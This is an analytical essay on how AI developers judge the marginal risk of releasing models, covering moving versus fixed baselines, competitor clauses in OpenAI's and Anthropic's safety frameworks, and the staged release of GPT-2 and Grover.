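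Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the first full statement of this approach for AI in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked analysts to establish six things: the threat, the risk without open-weight models, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add risk, how easily people could defend against the added risk, and the assumptions behind the analysis. Past studies of misuse had mostly covered only some of these, so they could not show how much risk open models added. For example, a test in which a model gives dangerous advice shows little about added risk if a search engine gives the same advice.

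Judging releases by marginal risk doesn't always favour publication. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their own steps for assessing this risk, they found more cause for concern about sexual images made without the subject's consent than about automated searches for software flaws.

By 2025, AI companies had built the idea of marginal risk into their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists the features of a risk that belongs in such a framework, starting with "heightened marginal risk". To meet this criterion, a model should be more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

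### Ten small releases

Suppose ten releases each raise the yearly chance of some harm by half a percentage point, and a rule forbids any release that adds more than one point. The table shows what happens if all ten releases go ahead.

| Release | Yearly chance of harm | Points added since the previous release | Points added since before release 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
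| 2 | 3.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.5 | 5.0 |

If the baseline moves, so that each release is compared with the one before it, the rule never applies, even though the total rises by five points. The rule applies at the third release if the baseline is fixed before the first.

The Frontier Model Forum calls these two approaches "static historical standards" and "marginal risk assessments". It warns that the second can lead to "risk creep", in which each model adds too little risk to cross a limit but many models together add a great deal. An irresponsible developer can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

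The Forum thinks the static approach also has problems. It could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and a company might not be able to keep to it without industry-wide standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, a comparison with 2023 would make new models appear responsible for some of the resulting danger.

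A fixed baseline also fails if each company counts only its own contribution. Suppose five companies make two of the ten releases each. Each company has added exactly one point since the start, so none has broken the rule, but the total is still five points. To prevent this, each company would have to count everyone's releases, and the company that made the third release would have to stop even though it had added only half a point itself.

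### What the frameworks use

In June 2025, the Forum's six member companies with published frameworks did not agree on a baseline. The table follows the Forum's account.

| Company | Comparison or condition |
|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material" uplift beyond other public research or existing tools |
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline for the first assessment, before safeguards |
| Google | May relax security if a model is not meaningfully different from widely available ones that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
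| Meta | "Net new" outcomes, impossible with existing tools, including other advanced models |
| Microsoft | Uplift beyond current tools and information, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if another company releases a similar system without comparable ones |

The choice of baseline can decide the result of a test. If 10% of beginners complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, 14% with last year's model and 17% with the new one, the new model's uplift is seven points over the internet and three over last year's model. A company that counts five points as significant would add safeguards only if it compared the new model with the internet.

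Google's condition about severe risks is weaker than it looks. As Face2Face showed, a capability may have caused no harm so far only because nobody has yet turned it into a convenient product. Including other advanced models in the comparison, as Meta does, creates a different problem because a rival's model may have filters that stop most misuse. A company that publishes equally capable weights without such filters gives people something they did not have before, even if the two models get identical test scores.

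### OpenAI's competitor clause

Some frameworks also set out what a company may do if a competitor is less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where a rival develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires.

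OpenAI sets three conditions. It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, sharing information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

These conditions rule out a simple race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its own to 51%, but no further. If the competitor had the same clause, it could not respond by weakening its safeguards, because OpenAI's would still be better. But the least careful company would set the minimum for everyone else.

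The condition about overall risk is less protective than it sounds, because OpenAI would assess it after the competitor had acted. If the competitor's release had already raised the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 5%, weaker safeguards at OpenAI might add only another 0.2 points. OpenAI could reasonably say that this was not a meaningful increase, and the competitor's three-point increase would then have become a reason to accept more risk.

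Another passage requires OpenAI's internal safety advisers to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" in every decision about whether safeguards are sufficient. These deployments are other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The passage doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the decision, so a changing baseline could influence a release without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause.

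These provisions may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated the model "Critical" on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 update, and OpenAI had posted no replacement on its *Safety* news page by 9 November.

Constantin also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A company that pays this while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage, which is why developers want such clauses. This links the slow drip problem to the defector problem, because one company's lack of restraint changes what the others consider acceptable.

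### Anthropic's change of February 2026

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also urge the US government to regulate.

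Despite this exception, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to, whatever its rivals did.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic previously planned strong safeguards that it could lower if its competitors did not match them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead starts with weaker requirements for future models, and Anthropic will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The company will keep its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons regardless, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether it would pause if it could not maintain them.

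Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Under one of these commitments, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost. This works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause because it ties Anthropic to the most careful company instead of the least careful one, although the cost condition leaves it considerable discretion.

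Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The new policy weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because claiming a small marginal risk is still the easiest way to justify a release. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve any Risk Report that relies partly on this argument. The reports must also assess overall risk, so readers should be able to see if the total keeps rising even when each addition is small.

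A company can pause development or release even when its policy allows it to continue. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive used an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), to announce a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a halt to the general release of new advanced models, but HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in starting the first main stage of training for the next model. It quotes Amodei as saying that the decision was precautionary and no safety incident had prompted it.

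### How fast the baseline moves

If developers compare each new model with what is freely available, the baseline rises as quickly as open-weight models improve. Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch used an index that combines many tests and put the average lag at about three months. AISI's mid-2026 estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks.

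The two Epoch figures come from different methods, so they don't prove that the lag shrank by three quarters in a year. AISI's successive estimates are a better comparison because they use similar tasks over time, and they also show the lag shrinking. An average over many subjects can hide a longer or shorter lag in the one that matters, so a biosecurity official would learn little from an index that mostly measures mathematics and programming.

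Suppose a company withholds a model in January because it would add two points to the risk of a cyberattack. If open models lag by four months, one will have the same capability by May. The company can then release its own model and truthfully say that it adds almost nothing to the risk. The rule has delayed access to the capability by only four months, though that may be valuable if defenders use the time.

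Open and closed developers can also move the baseline for each other. Suppose a closed developer is allowed to go half a point beyond the best open model, and an open developer is allowed to match the best closed model because its capabilities already exist. Each time the open developer catches up, the closed one can go half a point further without either breaking its rule. With a four-month lag, this can happen three times a year and add 1.5 points, while a seven-month lag would allow a little under 0.9.

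"Available" also needs a definition. A model that anyone can download may still take expensive hardware and expertise to run, while people who use the same model through a website need neither. A company that treats the two as equal overlooks the risk added by easier access, which was most of what changed when websites began to offer generated faces.

### Can one company rightly ask only what its own release changes?

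A company deciding whether to release a model can defend the marginal comparison as the right one for its decision because it doesn't control its rivals. If it holds back and they don't, it gives up the benefits of its model without preventing any harm.

This defence is sound if the company has counted everything that its release changes, including what others do next. In the ten-release example, suppose each release has a 60% chance of leading to another that would not otherwise have happened, because competitors can now cite it as their baseline. The first release then adds half a point directly, 0.3 through the second, 0.18 through the third, and so on. The expected total is about 1.2 points, which breaks the one-point rule.

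Marginal risk can also mislead when companies don't influence each other. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, and either model alone would have raised the risk by two points. Removing just one of the models would leave the risk just as high, so each has a marginal risk of zero. Yet together they added two points. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

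Parfit's view explains why the companies can't both be blameless, but not what either should do when the other is certain to go ahead. Holding back would then protect nobody. The marginal comparison is therefore reasonable for a company that can't influence its rivals, but a poor basis for rules that all of them will follow. The few companies that develop the most advanced models are closer to the second case, because they watch one another's releases and write clauses about them.

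### Fixed reference dates

The simplest fix is to compare each release with the tools available on a fixed date, as well as with current tools. Changes since a fixed date can add up, and large differences are easier to measure than small ones. A trial needs nearly 700 people in each group to detect a rise in beginners' success from 10% to 15%, but only about 60 in each to detect a rise from 10% to 30%. A company that compares each model only with the last one may never run a trial large enough to detect the difference, even when the total change since 2023 would be obvious.

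Comparing people who use AI with people who work without it becomes more artificial with time. Researchers can forbid a control group to use AI, but they can't make people forget what they have learned from it, and even ordinary web searches now return AI-written answers. Evaluators could reduce the problem by keeping the original tests, results and models so that they can repeat old comparisons.

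Comparison with a fixed date works less well as the basis for an automatic ban. Once a reckless company has pushed the total risk over the limit, every later release would break the rule, even those that add no risk. It would make more sense to attach different consequences to the two comparisons. A large marginal risk would be a reason to withhold a particular model, while a large total would be a reason for all developers to strengthen their safeguards and for governments to pay for better defences.

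Regulators could also move the reference date on a published schedule. Suppose the ten releases would otherwise come at two a year, and the regulator moves the date every two years. Developers could then make two releases in the first year, two in the third and two in the fifth, adding three points rather than five over five years. Moving the date slows the growth of risk but doesn't cap it, so each move should require an explanation of why the higher level is acceptable.

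### Cumulative limits and shared baselines

A stricter fix would cap total risk. *Responsible Scaling*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes stating thresholds as absolute risk above a given baseline. Its example is a 0.01 percentage-point (one in 10,000) chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI. Such a limit also needs a time period, because one in 10,000 per decade is ten times as strict as one in 10,000 per year.

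Dividing the total between companies is harder. If the first to release can use as much of it as they like, every company has a reason to hurry. If ten companies get equal shares, each may add a risk of one in 100,000, which is far too small for anyone to measure, and an eleventh company gets nothing. A government could sell or reassign the shares, as some do with pollution permits, but it can measure pollution much more accurately than the danger from a model. For now, a cumulative limit is more useful for triggering joint action than for setting each company's share.

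Companies could at least agree on what to compare their models with. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that each developer promise to be as strict as the industry's current standard, and share enough about its safeguards for others to know what that standard is. This would expose a company that fell behind the rest. But the standard could still move, so if most companies relaxed their safeguards together, all of them could keep the promise.

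In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. These measurements would be most useful if they included a fixed starting point and covered open-weight models, whose developers may not join any agreement. AISI already runs the same simulated attacks on several companies' models, so it could publish how much more attackers can do with the best available tools than they could on a chosen date. That would stop each company from picking the comparison that best suits its release, although AISI has no power to halt a release when the total increase becomes too high.

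## What do staged, delayed and restricted release achieve?

A developer that has worked out how much danger a release would add still has to decide whether and how to release. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort the options between publishing everything and publishing nothing by what researchers release, when they release it and who receives it.

### Several small decisions in place of one

Researchers can choose how much detail to include in a paper and whether to release the source code, the training data, the trained model or a finished program. They can publish immediately, on a fixed date, or after an outside event such as another team publishing the same technique. They can also revisit the decision at intervals, say every two months, or release progressively stronger versions. They can offer the material to everyone, or only to applicants, people who have passed an audit, or an informal circle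 of trusted groups.

A laboratory that releases its work in stages never has to declare the whole project safe or dangerous. Suppose it has built the system from paper 8 in the voice-cloning series, which fools 75% of listeners. It could publish the general method now, give sample recordings to people who build detectors, and let a few hospitals make voices for patients through a website. It could then reconsider every two months whether to publish the trained model.

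Someone must still judge how much detail is too much and which hospitals to trust, and neither judgment has a clear boundary. But the mistakes are smaller, because the laboratory can close the account of a hospital employee who misuses the website, whereas it could never recall a published model.

Developers can also build protections into the system. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest watermarks, proof of consent from the person imitated, and a central record of everything the system produces. They consider all of these imperfect and recommend using several together. Such choices are less of a break with scientific custom than they may seem. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers always publish a working system or everything needed to replicate one.

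### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs. About half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but thought only a few organisations would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the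 consequences.

OpenAI adopted the plan of releasing the model in stages only in May.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI provided with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes and a simple detection method |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
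| November | 1.5 billion | A trained detector and a description of the model's biases |

OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million, which OpenAI later corrected as a counting error.

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI explain that the intervals between releases were meant to leave time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how much human work this took, how soon others might publish a similar model, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model. It also believed many groups could already train something similar.

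### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to selected partners before releasing them to the public. By August, four research institutions were studying the full model. Cornell University examined whether readers believed its output, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after the model had been trained further on a particular subject.

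OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers at Cornell found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had chosen some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the study measured what a person could do with the model rather than what the model did alone. The Middlebury researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on the writings of four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that the copies could produce propaganda for them.

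Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its best detector caught about 95% of text from the full model, but OpenAI thought a detector working alone would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, because most text is genuine. If 100 of 10,000 articles were synthetic, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones would flag 95 synthetic articles and 495 genuine ones.

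OpenAI also looked for misuse. By November, it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done it. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

In Cornell's last result, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that these scores made it more inclined to publish the full model, because the increase over the version already available seemed small.

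The baseline moves when each model is compared with the last one released. Suppose OpenAI had decided in May to withhold any model that scored more than 0.7 points above its last release. The August and November versions would both have passed, with increases of 0.65 and 0.19 points. If OpenAI had gone straight from the 355-million-parameter version to the full model, the increase of 0.84 points would have broken the rule. Staged release can therefore create a slow drip problem by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

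In this case the decision was still reasonable, because other groups had published larger models by November and nobody had found serious misuse. OpenAI had also said in August that it might change its plans if a partner found a worrying result or people misused the 774-million-parameter version. Staged release is useful only if the developer is prepared to stop between stages and compares each version with the situation before the first release.

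### Copying GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, who had trained a model of the same size on his own, decided not to publish it. His copy turned out to be weaker than the original, but he explains in *Addendum* that publishing it might still have had some effect and would have undermined his message.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, made the opposite choice that month and released their own version of OpenAI's model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimate that training it from scratch took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. It predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most of the collections they tried. They released it partly to show that OpenAI's delay could not keep such models from anyone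 determined to have one.

The students had saved themselves much of the work by adapting the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington. Publishing that code had thus weakened the effect of another group's caution, even though Grover's developers had at first held back their own largest model.

A close equivalent of the full GPT-2 was therefore public about six months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI released the full model itself on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). But some organisations followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which develops language software, chose not to release a large model in May, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its model about the size of the GPT-2 models already available.

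### The case for releasing Grover

Grover's developers built it to write fake news so that they could study the threat and detect it. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers, one of the developers, argues that the same model is the best tool for both writing fake news and detecting it. Grover distinguished its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, depending on the assumptions about the attacker, and recognised 96% of GPT-2's articles without being trained on them.

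Zellers thought Grover posed little immediate danger. A propagandist needs articles that stick to a message, with suitable headlines and authors, and would have to guide Grover closely to get them. A well-funded attacker could also train a better model, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000. Zellers considered letting researchers query Grover without seeing its weights, but expected this either to fail to stop misuse or to hinder research on defences.

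OpenAI and the Grover team both expected that others could copy their models, but they disagreed about the danger. OpenAI feared misleading news articles, and the Cornell results made it more cautious, whereas Zellers thought current models were too weak to do significant damage. OpenAI concluded that a delay would give people time to prepare, but Zellers thought defenders couldn't prepare without the model. Even so, the Grover team also released its models in stages. It published the smaller ones at once and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied, then published it for everyone some months later.

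### Critics of the delay

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the fast.ai website published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which set out a case for release because its writer thought that side had received too little serious attention. The writer did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, was harsher, suggesting that withholding the model was either futile or a way to attract publicity.

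In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, Hugh Zhang bases his criticism on a distinction between destructive and deceptive technologies. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from them, so governments have to control access to uranium, whereas knowing that photographs can be altered makes us harder to fool. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people suspected it, but Photoshop is now so familiar that it causes relatively little harm. Zhang expected the same to happen with synthetic text. He thought that if OpenAI really feared someone would quickly abuse its model, it should delay the release only briefly and commit to a date.

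The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* responds that fake media is easier to produce than ever, and that people rely more than ever on social media for the truth. Zhang's comparison also leaves out the harm of general suspicion. People who learn to doubt every recording may also doubt a genuine one of a politician taking a bribe. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention a cabinet minister in Malaysia whose supporters could dismiss a damaging video as a possible fake.

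By August, opinions were less divided. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped to develop Grover, praised OpenAI's intentions but wondered whether the decision had needed so much fanfare.

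### How much the GPT-2 case can prove

The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to delay the full model. The delay may have discouraged abusers, GPT-2 may never have been good enough to interest them, or spammers may have used it without anyone noticing. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February.

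The case is better evidence about how long a delay can last. Two students needed about six months and $50,000 worth of computing to end this one, and a better-funded group could have been quicker. Students couldn't afford to train a model that costs $100 million, but a rival company or a government could. Delaying the release of such a model might therefore hold most people back for longer but have no effect on the most capable attackers.

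Between stages, OpenAI also learned things it could not have learned from the smallest model alone, such as how the credibility of the text changed with model size. It could have run some of these studies with partners without publishing any version. But publishing the smaller models let several outsiders build detectors and useful programs, including one that completes computer code.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

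The dispute over Grover was about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a published model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) break this question into parts in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

How much a release helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another, and on whether they can understand and use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. Code helps people who could not write it from the description in a paper, and trained weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

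For defenders, the same two considerations matter, along with three more: how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put into general use. Suppose criminals would commit 5,000 voice frauds a year without a certain paper, and the paper lets others attempt 2,000 more. If it also helps banks build a system that blocks 30% of all attempts, the number of successful frauds falls to 4,900. If few banks install the system, so that it blocks only 10%, the number rises to 6,300. A reviewer therefore can't judge the paper's effect without knowing how banks will respond.

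Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuses that somebody else will soon publish the same result and that a paper adds only a little to earlier work. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt. This directly addresses the slow drip problem, since each author in the voice-cloning series could truthfully say that their own paper added little. Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss judging a whole strand of research instead of each paper separately.

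Their advice suits a journal or a professional society better than a single laboratory, because a journal can affect the outcome by applying the same rule to many laboratories. As the earlier discussion of marginal risk showed, a laboratory that holds back while ten others publish may protect nobody.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Both sides in the GPT-2 debate drew on computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker privately, wait for a repair, and then publish. Security professionals call this "responsible disclosure", and OpenAI described its decision as an experiment in it. Gokaslan used the same comparison against OpenAI, noting that the delay for a software flaw is often only about a month.

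Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing software flaws after a short delay tends to help defenders. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, and the repair removes it completely and installs automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own.

A cloned voice exploits our habit of recognising people by how they sound. This habit is useful, and a software update can't remove it. Banks could try to detect cloned voices, but that might require monitoring private calls and a great deal of computing, and would sometimes flag real customers. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's developers used their detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the developers trained the detector on many new examples.

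Physical locks have a similar problem. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand all over the world.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of publication, such as faster science and economic growth, so a paper that slightly helps criminals might still be worth publishing. Their argument is convincing for voices and text. It applies less well to an AI model whose main danger is finding software flaws, because programmers can repair those flaws and distribute the repair.

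### Restricted access in 2026

This difference helps explain why AI companies restricted their strongest cyber models in 2026. Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's simulated network attack. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, then released it with different levels of cyber capability for different users. It shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

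These companies chose which users could have access, whereas OpenAI had chosen which model sizes to release in 2019. They also kept the weights on their own computers, so they could monitor how people used a model and withdraw access from anyone who abused it. This makes the access ratchet less of a worry, at least until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks, which is roughly how long such a restriction can help. Suppose defenders with early access find 1,000 serious flaws and repair 150 a month. After four months, 400 flaws would remain for attackers with an open model to find, and after seven months none would. If the defenders repaired only 50 a month, 650 would remain even after seven months. A developer could therefore do as much good by helping with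 repairs as by extending the delay.

The benefit of staged release also depends on who gets early access. A large software company can repair its own products and send the fix to millions of customers. A small hospital with old equipment may not know that it has the flaw, and the delay will do little to protect it if it is left out of the programme.

### Controlled access to biological data

In 2012, US officials could not find a practical way to share the details of the H5N1 papers with only selected readers. An October 2025 study in *Science* shows that a journal can make such an arrangement work. Researchers led by a team at Microsoft tested the software that DNA manufacturers use to check customers' orders, and found that some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could get past it. They worked with the software's makers to improve it before publishing.

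*Science* published the paper but let its authors withhold some of the data and code. The non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science keeps this material and decides which researchers may have it, with stricter conditions for the riskier parts.

As with a software flaw, the defence against what the study described was a better program that a limited number of companies could install, and the delay gave them time to do so. A similar delay would help much less with a paper on how to make a virus more contagious, because a vaccine can take years to develop and may never work.

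Any such arrangement should also provide for lifting the restriction. In 2013, Californian researchers withheld the sequence of a botulinum toxin, and they had good reason to until tests showed that existing antitoxins worked. Someone has to make that kind of check for every restricted file, possibly for decades.

### The costs of restriction

Restriction gives power to whoever decides on access. OpenAI chose which partners could study GPT-2. According to Zellers, it demonstrated the full model to journalists while researchers working on defences at first had only a weaker version. A company could use the same discretion to favour friendly researchers over critics or to protect a commercial secret. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established procedures would reduce this danger by making it harder for laboratories to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for restricting access.

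Withholding a model also prevents outsiders from checking claims about it. Zhang noted that OpenAI's best samples were hand-picked, and that the unicorns in its well-known story had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He trusted OpenAI's results because its earlier work had been open, but feared that less honest groups would make claims that nobody could test. This matters even more when a company says that its unreleased model is dangerous, since the claim is also good advertising.

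Small groups bear much of the burden of vetting, both as applicants and as developers. The Grover team checked every applicant itself, using its own rules, and found this slow and far from ideal. If each check took three hours, checking 30 teams would take 90 hours, which a university group can manage. Checking a thousand would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half full-time for one person.

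Ovadya and Whittlestone propose an outside organisation that would vet researchers once for many projects. They say laboratories now often just search for applicants' names online. Such an organisation could make research more open, because a laboratory that withholds a model because it has no time to vet anyone could share it with people already approved. But it would have to recognise independent researchers and people in poorer countries, who may lack a well-known employer to vouch for them.

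### Should the effort go into defences instead?

Some critics would put all this effort into defences instead. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it prevented copying, because such models were the best available tools for spotting their own output. Zellers likewise wanted community rules that discouraged releasing an attack before a defence against it existed.

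Their argument is strong where defenders need the same model as attackers and many groups can afford to build it. Even then, defenders could receive the model before everyone else, as 30 teams did with Grover, which would keep most of the benefit Cohen describes.

Defence is less promising as a complete alternative. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that big technology companies employ many AI researchers and might discover what they need for defence without any publication, while a small-time fraudster probably could not make the same discoveries alone. In that case publication helps the attacker more, however much money goes into defence. Some defences also depend on secrecy. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of spam filters, which work less well once spammers know exactly how they operate.

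Delaying a release therefore helps only if people use the time to build defences, and they need that time to build them. If OpenAI had held GPT-2 back for nine months and nobody had studied detection, the public would have been no safer in November than in February. The studies at Cornell and elsewhere gave the delay a purpose, although the detection rate was still only about 95% after them. A developer that plans to restrict a release should be able to name the defence it is waiting for, the people building it, and the date it will check whether they have finished.
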